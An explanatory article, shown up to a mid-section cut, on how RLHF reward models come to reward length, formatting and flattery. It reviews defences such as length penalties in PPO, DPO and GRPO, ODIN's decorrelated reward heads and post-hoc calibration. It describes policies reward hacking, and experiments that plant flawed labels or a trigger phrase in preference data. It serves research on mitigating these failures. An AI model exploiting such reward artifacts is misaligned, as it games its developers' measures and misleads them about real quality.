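# Penalising named artifacts as a defence against reward hacking, and the shortcuts it leaves open

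## How a reward model comes to reward the wrong features

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system raises its score without getting better at the task the score was meant to measure. In language models, the score usually comes from a second model trained on people's choices between answers, and the hacked answers tend to be longer, use more headings and bullet points, or agree with whatever the user has just claimed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) classes these cases as "feature-level exploitation" and rates it the most common form of reward hacking. One family of defences names such a feature and penalises it, but how much this can achieve depends on how the feature came to affect the score.

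### From comparisons to a score

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on these comparisons. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure in four stages: developers fine-tune a language model on example answers, collect preferences between pairs of its answers, train a reward model on those preferences, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Either a person or another AI model may choose the better answer in each pair.

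The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. To connect such numbers to choices, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It sets the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

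where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If one answer scores 2 and the other 1, the gap is 1 and the first should win about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give an even chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser.

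The formula uses only the differences between the rewards for answers to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. That is harmless, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out a more troublesome ambiguity. Many different reward functions can explain the same set of preferences, so a feature with no bearing on quality can be impossible to tell apart from one that matters.

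### How training uses the score

The language model in training is the policy, written $\pi$: for each prompt, a probability distribution over possible answers. What the designers would like to maximise is the true reward, the quality they actually want. They have only the reward model's approximation of it, so they maximise that, and charge the policy for moving away from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

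Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that this penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

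The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it by folding the reward into the divergence. What remains, apart from a term that does not depend on the policy, is $-\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, and this is greatest when the two coincide. So the ideal result of training is the starting policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. An answer that scores one point higher than another gains on it by a factor of 2.7 when $\beta = 1$, and by a factor of about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. Small differences in score can therefore become very large differences in behaviour. Real training only approaches this optimum,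 but it moves in that direction.

Developers can use the same equation to avoid training a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward, substitute the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, where $Z(x)$ cancels, and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), still contains an implicit reward, so any feature of the preference data that misleads a reward model can also mislead a DPO policy.

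Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to optimise against a reward model, because it doesn't train the policy. It draws N answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The reward model ranks the chosen answer above a fresh draw with probability N/(N+1), which is over 98% for N = 64. The usual formula for the resulting divergence from the starting policy is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, about 3.2 for N = 64. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that no policy at the same divergence can beat this win rate by as much as one percentage point. However, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) constructs a model with only two possible outputs for which the formula and the exact divergence can differ without limit. Best-of-N takes little compute and no tuning, so it is a convenient way to find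 out what a reward model scores highly.

### One pair of answers

Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread dough rise?" Answer A uses short headings and explains that yeast gives off carbon dioxide, which the gluten in the dough traps. Answer B is a single paragraph that attributes the rising to the warmth of the kitchen. A labeller picks A because its explanation is right.

A very crude reward model might register only two features, a correct explanation and headings, and score an answer by adding up a weight for each. Both weights start at zero, so the predicted chance that A wins is 50%. One training step of size 1 raises the weight of every feature that A has and B lacks by the prediction error, 0.5, so both weights become 0.5. The gap between the answers' scores is now 1, the predicted chance is 73%, and headings count exactly as much as the explanation. If every pair in the data looked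 like this one, the weights would stay equal however long training went on. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) states the general version of this problem, which is that when a superficial feature and real quality are perfectly correlated, ordinary reward model training cannot determine whether the feature influenced the labellers at all.

In real data, the worse answer in a pair sometimes has headings, and such pairs pull the reward model's weight on headings back down. Enough of them would reduce the weight to zero if the model could measure correctness perfectly and labellers cared about nothing else, but neither condition is realistic. The model detects headings easily and correctness with difficulty. Because careful writers tend to supply both, headings still predict whatever part of quality the model misses. Some labellers also just like headings.

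In the extreme case, the reward model detects only headings. If the answer with headings wins 80% of the comparisons in which only one answer has them, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives headings a weight of $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. Liu and colleagues likewise point out that if 80% of winning answers are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

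*Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted linear preference models with 50 features to public collections of human preferences. On one of them, HH-RLHF, "is structured with clear, distinct sections" received a weight of 0.206, compared with 0.283 for "includes educational content". On another, SHP, "is longer and more detailed" received 0.170 and "conveys surprise or unexpectedness" received 0.217. These numbers don't measure how much of each weight is justified. Clear sections do help a reader, and users often ask for detail, but the reason for weighting surprise above detail is less clear.

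Correlation with good writing is only one reason a reward model comes to reward the wrong features. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes others. Annotators may mislabel a whole group of examples in the same way, for instance by marking every long paragraph as effective. The choice of what to annotate may create an accidental pattern, as when every translation containing "united nations" happens to be a good one. Some kinds of text may also be missing from the data, so the model can only extrapolate their scores.

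### What optimisation does to the feature

A misplaced weight on headings does little harm while the reward model only ranks answers like those it was trained on, because headings and quality go together in those answers. Problems start when a language model is trained to maximise the score.

The weight of 1.39 also applies to prompts where headings add nothing, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" Suppose the starting policy uses headings in one answer out of five, and answers with and without them are equally likely to be correct. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum multiplies the probability of each answer with headings, relative to those without, by $e^{1.39/0.5}$, which is about 16, and their share rises from 20% to 80%. With $\beta = 0.25$ it rises to 98%. Best-of-N has a similar effect. If only headings separate the scores, the best of eight samples will have them 83% of the time.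 In each case the average score rises but the answers are no more accurate. A real reward model also reads the prompt, and could learn that headings suit a long explanation and not a one-word answer, but only if the comparisons covered both.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe two ways that rewarding a feature can go wrong, using length as their example. First, length may accompany quality because both have a common cause, such as having more information to convey. Selecting for length then produces longer answers without the extra information. Second, length may indicate quality within the range that the training data covered, but optimisation pushes answers well past that range, to a point where more length no longer helps. To study the consequences, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained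 smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses this setup, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

Pang and colleagues treated Sudoku as a writing task in which a generator sees the start of a grid and continues it. They trained a reward model on a million grids, half labelled valid and half invalid. Of those labelled valid, 500 (0.05% of all the data) were actually invalid, and these were the only grids in the set that ended in 7. The reward model reached 99.3% accuracy on held-out grids, but it also accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that it was tested on. After reinforcement learning against this reward, around 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the correct continuations,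 and fewer than 15% were valid. When a generator was trained only to imitate the positive examples, including the mislabelled ones, 74.7% of its grids were valid. The networks were tiny and the researchers planted the flaw deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in large models. It does show that a reward model can be highly accurate on a fixed test set and still fail almost completely on the text a policy produces after training against it.

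Liu and colleagues tried something similar with a 9-billion-parameter language model. They put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of a random 10% of the preferred answers in the training data and trained an ordinary reward model on it. They then used the reward model to choose the best of 8 or 64 samples, some of which carried the phrase. It was more susceptible to the phrase than a reward model trained by a method designed to make it ignore such features.

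### Reward hacking, artifacts and shortcuts

Definitions of reward hacking vary in strictness. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a measured reward and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Its example is a robot whose owner wants three rooms cleaned but whose reward counts only the attic. The robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. Almost any learned reward is hackable by this standard, so the definition is little help in telling better rewards from worse ones. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sets a less demanding standard for the measured reward. It has to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a starting policy, and hacking occurs when optimisation leaves the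 true reward lower than it was under that policy.

A looser definition of reward hacking works better for judging defences. It is close to the one Pang and colleagues use, and covers anything that raises the measured reward without raising the true reward. Under this definition, a policy that puts headings on everything without becoming more accurate is hacking its reward, even if it is no worse than when it began.

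An artifact is a feature of a response that the reward model rewards more than its contribution to quality justifies. Headings that help a reader deserve some credit, so only the excess is an artifact. Deciding whether a feature deserves any credit takes a formal test, which is described later. Liu and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for features that depend on the responses alone and not on the prompt. Length and formatting fit that definition, but flattery fits poorly because agreement with the user's opinion can only be recognised by reading the prompt.

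A model takes a shortcut when it uses an artifact to score well without doing the intended task. The word comes from work on image classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass they stand on misses a cow on a beach.

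An artifact is in the reward model, where it can exist without having any effect. The Sudoku reward model, for example, already overrated grids ending in 7 before anyone trained a generator against it. A shortcut is in the policy, and appears when optimisation leads the policy to exploit the artifact. A defence can target the artifact by correcting the score, or the shortcut by discouraging the behaviour.

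### Defences with a list and without one

The most direct defence is to list the bad features and act on each. For length, developers can subtract a penalty while the policy trains, build a reward model whose quality score carries no information about length, or adjust for length when they compare finished models. These are named-artifact controls, since somebody has to specify the artifact first. They are easy to understand, and developers can easily check that the named feature has gone down. But they only target the features on the list. Liu and colleagues observe that not all artifacts are observable, and Lamparth and colleagues argue that suppressing one can push the policy onto another that correlates with it.

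Other defences don't need a list of artifacts. Some change how the reward model learns, so that it must rely on what makes an answer good for its prompt. Others limit how hard the policy optimises the score, as the KL penalty does, on the view that an artifact does little harm if the policy never optimises far enough to exploit it. Both approaches can in principle protect against features that nobody has thought of. But the first assumes that the new training signal isolates quality, and the second assumes that the starting policy is worth staying close to.

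## Penalising a named feature during training

The simplest defence against a named artifact is to leave the reward model unchanged and penalise the policy for the unwanted feature during training. Length is the usual target, because a program can count tokens exactly and answers tend to get longer when developers train a policy to be helpful.

### How much of the gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of RLHF's apparent success came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to open questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange and treats upvotes as preferences. RLCD contains dialogues, each with a better and a worse reply written by a language model prompted in two different ways. Training with proximal policy optimisation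 (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

Longer answers might also have been better, so the researchers tried to separate the effect of length from other improvements. They sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared reward scores before and after training within each bin. Any gain within a bin must come from something other than length. These gains made up 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the starting answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because few answers from before and after training fell into the same bins. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, it was 15%, which still attributes most of the improvement to length.

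They then dropped the reward model and trained on length alone, with a reward of $1 - \big|\,|y|/L - 1\,\big|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The reward is highest when the answer is at the target length $L$, which they set between 120 and 250 tokens. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared the trained policies' answers with those of the starting policy. The length-only policy won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the learned reward won 58%, 58% and 63%.

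Any preference the simulated annotators have for long answers can't fully explain the length-only policy's win rate. Picking the longest of eight samples from the starting policy gave even longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD, but these won only 48% and 52% of the time. Dropping the KL penalty also cut the length-only policy's win rate, from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so a policy rewarded for length has to add more descriptive content. If so, some of the extra length was useful, and a penalty on length will remove some of that too.

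The same study tried several ways of limiting length during reinforcement learning: tripling the KL coefficient, replacing overlong answers with others from the batch, rescaling the rewards, and subtracting a penalty for length. Wherever training succeeded, answers were still longer than the starting policy's, and the reward was lower than under standard PPO. The annotators preferred these policies to standard PPO in 41% to 49% of comparisons. The length penalty trained successfully only on RLCD, where it cut the average answer from 94 tokens under standard PPO to 72. The resulting policy won 44% of comparisons with standard PPO, against 37% for the starting policy, so it kept about half of standard PPO's improvement over the starting policy.

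Changing the preference data sometimes worked better. On Stack, the researchers discarded pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting policy, and beat standard PPO 57% of the time. The same treatment left the WebGPT reward model barely better than chance and the RLCD one almost as biased towards length as before. The researchers concluded that the reward model was the main source of the problem. The WebGPT reward model was weak even before the data was changed, matching 61.5% of held-out labels, compared with 55.7% for always choosing the longer answer.

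### Subtracting a charge per token

In its plainest form, the penalty replaces the reward $r(x,y)$ with

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,|y|,$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of a token. The version that Singhal and colleagues used adds $(1 - |y|/N)\,\sigma_r$ to the reward, with $N$ close to the starting policy's average length and $\sigma_r$ a running standard deviation of the rewards. Apart from a term that is the same for every answer in a batch, this is a subtractive penalty with $\lambda = \sigma_r/N$. An answer of length $2N$ loses one standard deviation of reward relative to an answer of length $N$.

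Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 to a 150-token answer and 2.6 to a 400-token answer that contains the same information plus padding. The longer answer scores 0.6 higher and has 250 more tokens, so the ranking flips once the length penalty $\lambda$ exceeds $0.6/250 = 0.0024$ per token.

| λ per 100 tokens | 150-token answer | 400-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.60 |
| 0.10 | 1.85 | 2.20 |
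| 0.24 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 0.30 | 1.55 | 1.40 |

With a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.5, training to the optimum without a penalty would raise the odds of the padded answer against the short one by a factor of $e^{0.6/0.5}$, about 3.3. At $\lambda = 0.30$, the odds would instead shift towards the short answer by a factor of about 1.3.

The same penalty favours the worse answer on a different prompt, which asks how to fix a bicycle puncture. A 150-token answer leaves out checking the tyre for the thorn, which could puncture the tube again if it is still there, and a 400-token answer covers every step. The reward model again gives 2.0 and 2.6, but this time the longer answer is better, and $\lambda = 0.30$ favours the shorter one. No single value of $\lambda$ ranks both pairs correctly, because the padded answer wins the first pair when $\lambda$ is below 0.24 and the incomplete answer wins the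 second when $\lambda$ is above 0.24.

A fixed $\lambda$ would work if the reward model over-rewarded every extra token by the same amount, because $\lambda$ could then cancel the excess exactly. Here the reward model over-rewards length by 0.6 on one prompt and not at all on the other. The right $\lambda$ can also change during training. The penalised reward is uncorrelated with length only if $\lambda$ equals the covariance of reward and length divided by the variance of length, and both change with the policy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, make a similar point about the penalty in *A Long Way to Go*, whose coefficient depends on the spread of the rewards but not on how they vary with length. They settled for a hand-tuned constant.

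In *ODIN*, training with a length penalty succeeded on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, using both PPO and a simpler algorithm called ReMax. GPT-4 compared the results with the original model's answers on 300 open-ended prompts. Since GPT-4 favours long answers, the researchers plotted its verdicts against average length and compared the best score each method reached at a given length. The penalty improved on the unpenalised reward under both algorithms, but by less than retraining the reward model to separate length from quality. The failures on WebGPT and Stack therefore probably came from set-up and tuning. Tuning takes work, however. *ODIN* also varied the KL coefficient, limits on the reward and other training settings, and found no simple rule for choosing them together.

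### A length penalty for direct preference optimisation

DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons, so there is no separate reward to subtract a penalty from. It still lengthens answers. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues saw the average answer length rise from 100 tokens to 164.

The implicit reward in DPO is the one for which the policy $\pi$ would be the ideal result of training:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

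Writing $h$ for the winner's lead over the loser, in which $Z(x)$ cancels,

$$h = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(h)$ over the recorded preferences. This pushes up the winner's probability relative to the loser's, measured against where each one started.

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put the penalty in one step earlier. They assume that $r$ is still the reward behind people's choices, but ask for the policy that maximises $r(x,y) - \lambda|y|$ minus the usual KL penalty. The ideal policy becomes

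$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda|y|)/\beta},$$

and solving for the reward leaves an extra term:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) + \lambda|y|.$$

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the length-regularised loss,

$$-\log\sigma\big(h + \lambda(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big).$$

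The new term changes how much the policy learns from each pair, because the size of an update is proportional to the probability the model currently gives to the losing response being preferred. Before training, $h = 0$ and this probability is 0.5 for every pair under ordinary DPO. With the new term and $\lambda = 0.01$ per token, it falls to 0.27 if the winner is 100 tokens longer and rises to 0.73 if the winner is 100 tokens shorter. The policy learns less from pairs where the longer response wins because length already accounts for those wins.

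The experiments used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on assistant dialogues (HH) and summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). In the dialogues, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Ordinary DPO amplified that small difference, producing answers about twice as long as those in the data. The regularised version kept answers much closer in length to the starting policy's. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant.

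The difference is clearer when answers are equally long. Ordinary DPO can also keep answers short if $\beta$ is high, but then the policy hardly moves from its starting point. Regularised policies with a low $\beta$ matched those lengths, moved further from the starting policy, and had win rates close to 20% higher on the dialogues and close to 15% higher on the summaries. Park and colleagues also followed one pair of dialogue runs through two passes over the data. Ordinary DPO almost doubled its answer length within the first tenth of a pass, and its win rate peaked there. The regularised run kept improving and finished with a higher win rate and answers nearly half as long.

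The penalty restrained the behaviour but does not seem to have removed the underlying bias. The researchers treated each trained policy as an implicit reward model and checked how its scores varied with length. On the original training data, there was little or no correlation. On answers the policies had written themselves, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in score, and the bias towards longer answers was significant both with and without regularisation.

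### Scaling the reward by length

A subtracted penalty also lets the policy gain reward without improving its answers, since it can always write less. This is easiest to see in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt. GRPO measures how many standard deviations each answer's reward is above or below the group's average, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

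Suppose four answers to a maths problem have 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, and all four are wrong and score zero. Plain GRPO gets no training signal from this group because every answer has the same reward. If developers subtract a length penalty of $\lambda$ per token, the shortest answer's reward is 1.34 standard deviations above average and the longest's is 1.34 below. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\lambda$, so these figures are the same however small the penalty is. The policy therefore learns to be brief on problems it can't solve.

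Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply instead. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, first puts rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and then computes

$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y)\cdot\frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,|y|/\bar\ell},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the answers in the group and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A wrong answer that scores zero still scores zero at any length. With $\alpha = 0.33$, the value for mathematics, a correct answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. Because the yardstick is the group's own average, a hard problem that needs long answers gets a larger allowance than an easy one.

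The effect of a length penalty depends on how length is measured. An earlier method measured each answer's length in standard deviations from the group's average. On easy problems, answers have similar lengths, so the standard deviation is tiny and a few extra tokens bring a large penalty. In a test by Li and colleagues with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, that method cut answers on the MATH500 benchmark to about 1,300 tokens, and the score fell to 76.0 at one penalty strength and 60.5 at another. Plain GRPO scored 87.2 with 5,788 tokens, and the rescaled reward scored 88.7 with 2,405.

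They also report that every subtractive penalty they compared with rescaling shortened answers quickly and lowered the task reward. *ODIN* reported less negative results with different algorithms and models, so this finding may not hold outside GRPO. Multiplying doesn't remove the problem completely either. If four answers all score 0.1, only length separates them, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.1 just as it cancelled $\lambda$. Chat answers rarely tie exactly, because a reward model gives them finely graded scores.

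The researchers choose the largest $\alpha$ at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost never falls below the group's average. For chat this was 0.00133, so doubling an answer's length from the group's average reduces its reward by only about 0.13%. Such a small penalty can still have an effect because the method converts chat scores to a 0-to-1 scale by passing an answer's lead over a reference answer through the logistic function. Leads of 2 and 3 points become 0.88 and 0.95, a gap much larger than the penalty. Leads of 7 and 8 become 0.9991 and 0.9997, which are close enough for the penalty to decide between them. This probably explains why answers in the chat experiments first grew and later shrank, with length starting to matter once most scores were close to 1.

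The chat experiments trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with its reasoning mode off. The main test was Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers to difficult user requests.

| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 |
| Plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 |
| Rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of the answers, while rescaling scored slightly higher with almost no change in length. The judge's scores were not corrected for length, and judges of this kind usually favour longer answers, so the comparison, if anything, understates the benefit of rescaling. On AlpacaEval, which adjusts its win rates for length, the smaller Qwen3-4B started at 40.1 and ended at 33.9 with plain GRPO and 44.1 with rescaling.

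### The case for a direct penalty

A length penalty takes almost no computation. It needs no new preference data and no retrained reward model, so developers can use it with a reward model they cannot change. It also works without a reward model, as in mathematics tasks where a program checks the final answer. Li and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 52.4% to 60.1%, while average response length fell from 13,213 tokens to 7,923.

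A length penalty is also easy to inspect. Anyone can calculate how much 100 extra tokens reduce the reward, then check whether the answers got shorter after training. In these studies the answers usually did get shorter, and with a well-chosen penalty the judges' ratings held steady or improved. This is strong evidence for using a length penalty when verbosity is the developer's only complaint.

There is much less evidence on what else changed. Singhal and colleagues tracked length, reward and simulated preference. Park and colleagues tracked length, GPT-4's win rate and divergence from the starting policy, and they warn that their method may not help with exploitation other than verbosity. *ODIN* judged its length penalty by GPT-4's verdicts and human ratings at comparable lengths, and Li and colleagues reported benchmark scores and length. None of these directly measures formatting, flattery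 or how confident the answers sound. Length also isn't always the feature a policy exploits. When Singhal and colleagues trained against a reward model for harmlessness, answers didn't get longer but eventually began to look strange in other ways. In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a subtractive length penalty shortened the answers and made the model state higher confidence in them.

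## Removing a named feature from the reward model

A length penalty doesn't remove the reward model's preference for length, so developers have to retune the penalty for each new reward model. Several groups have instead tried to correct the reward model's score so that length alone doesn't raise it. Their methods differ in how they identify the part of the score that comes from length and in how they define removing it.

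### A second model to absorb length

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, train two reward models together and then throw one away. The "main expert" has 7 billion parameters and is supposed to learn what people want. The "bias-only expert" has 560 million and is supposed to learn length. Training multiplies the two experts' probabilities and rescales the result, a technique known as a product of experts. For a pair of answers, this amounts to adding the experts' score gaps:

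$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\Delta_{\text{main}} + \Delta_{\text{bias}}\big),$$

where each $\Delta$ is one expert's score for $y_1$ minus its score for $y_2$.

Suppose the bias-only expert gives the longer answer an 80% chance of winning and the main expert still gives each answer 50%. If the longer answer won, the prediction error is 0.2, compared with 0.5 if the main expert were trained alone, so the main expert learns little from that pair. If the shorter answer won, the error is 0.8 and the main expert learns a lot. The length term that Park and colleagues added to DPO reweights pairs in the same way, but uses a fixed formula instead of a learned model.

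Nothing in the loss refers to length, so Shen and colleagues steer the small expert towards learning it indirectly, with a higher learning rate and random noise added to its input. The noise blurs the meaning of the words but leaves their number unchanged. They expect a small model trained this way to pick up only crude patterns, of which length is the most obvious.

After training, the main expert alone supplies the reward for PPO. On the HH dialogues, ordinary PPO lengthened a policy's average answer from 513 to 689 (probably characters, since the limit was 512 tokens). PPO with the main expert lengthened it to 586. Human judges preferred the main-expert policy to the ordinary one 57% of the time, counting ties as half, and GPT-4 did so 60% of the time. The correlation between reward and length fell for all three reward models tested, but never to zero. The largest drop was from 0.39 to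 0.24.

It is less clear that the small expert learned only length. A policy trained on its score alone did write long answers, averaging 684, and a separate reward model rated them below the starting policy's. But in a test with BLOOMZ models, the small expert picked the preferred answer about 67% of the time, almost as often as the main expert. Preferred answers in HH are only about 5% longer than rejected ones on average, so length alone probably can't explain that accuracy. If the small expert also learned something about quality, training put less pressure on the main expert to learn it.

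### Two scores from one model

*ODIN* uses the actual token counts. Its reward model has two outputs, or heads, which read the same internal representation of the answer. One produces a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$. Training fits their sum to the recorded preferences:

$$\mathcal{L}^R = -\log\sigma\big(r^Q(x,y_w) + r^L(x,y_w) - r^Q(x,y_l) - r^L(x,y_l)\big).$$

This loss alone gives the model no reason to put length in one head and quality in the other, so a further loss separates them:

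$$\mathcal{L}^L = \big|\rho(r^Q, |y|)\big| - \rho(r^L, |y|).$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, a measure of how closely two quantities follow a straight line, computed over a batch of training examples. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the correlation with length is 0 for the quality score and 1 for the length score. The length head can then account for whatever length predicts about the labellers' choices, so the quality head doesn't have to.

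A third loss, $\mathcal{L}^O = |W_Q W_L^\top|$, acts on the weights that the two heads apply to the shared representation. It is zero when the weight vectors are at right angles, so each head uses a different direction. A quality head with all its weights at zero would also make this loss zero and have no correlation with length, so the researchers fix the size of the weights to rule that out. The complete loss adds the three parts, with the extra terms weighted by constants that the researchers set to 1. Reinforcement learning then uses $r^Q$ and discards $r^L$.

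The researchers trained this model on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. On held-out pairs, the quality head's score had a correlation of −0.03 with length. Kendall's rank correlation with length, which compares orderings rather than exact values, was 0.42 for an ordinary reward model and 0.01 for the quality head. Accuracy hardly changed, at 69.2% for the quality head and 70.1% for the ordinary model.

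The policies trained on the quality score also improved. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, GPT-4 judged them better than policies of similar length trained with penalties and clipping, even though the penalty and clipping methods had a larger tuning budget. Eight college students compared answers from policies matched for average length and also preferred those trained on the quality score, by a margin that grew with length.

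### Zero correlation is not independence

The abstract of the *ODIN* preprint says the method "almost eliminates" the reward's correlation with length. The published version drops the "almost", which is fair given a coefficient of −0.03. But a correlation of zero rules out only a linear relationship on the data used to measure it, so the reward can still depend on length.

Suppose a reward model adds 1 point to answers of 100 or 300 tokens and nothing to answers of 200. On a set with equal numbers of each, the correlation between this bonus and length is zero, because the fall from 100 to 200 cancels the rise from 200 to 300, even though the bonus depends only on length. If a policy's answers mostly run from 200 to 300 tokens, it gets a larger bonus by writing more. A correlation measured on that policy's answers would be strongly positive, although the reward model hasn't changed.

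Another gap opens when the correlation mixes answers to different prompts. Here are four scores for two prompts:

| | Shorter answer | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 100 tokens, score 1.0 | 200 tokens, score 2.0 |
| Prompt B | 300 tokens, score 0.5 | 400 tokens, score 1.5 |

Across the four answers, the correlation between length and score is again zero, but on each prompt the longer answer scores a full point more, which gives it a 73% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula. The correlation is zero because the answers to prompt B are longer and have lower scores overall. Those lower scores don't increase the reward model's training loss, since preferences determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. They also don't discourage the policy from writing longer answers, because it too chooses between answers to one prompt at a time.

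Something like this may have happened in *ODIN*, which computes its correlation with length across prompts. The labellers chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The new reward model agreed with them on 82.4% of those pairs, but on only 45.4% of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer. These figures imply that it preferred the longer answer in roughly 73% of all pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model, whose accuracies were 86.8% and 39.3%. So the correlation nearly vanished, while the preference for longer answers shrank by about five percentage points. Some of that preference may be deserved, since longer answers can contain more, but the correlation is a poor measure of how much of it remained.

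The researchers expected perfect decorrelation to be hard, partly because they train on small batches and partly because the reward model has to score unfamiliar answers during reinforcement learning.

### Subtracting a fitted curve

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores afterwards. They assume that each score is the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on a measurable feature, in this case length:

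$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|).$$

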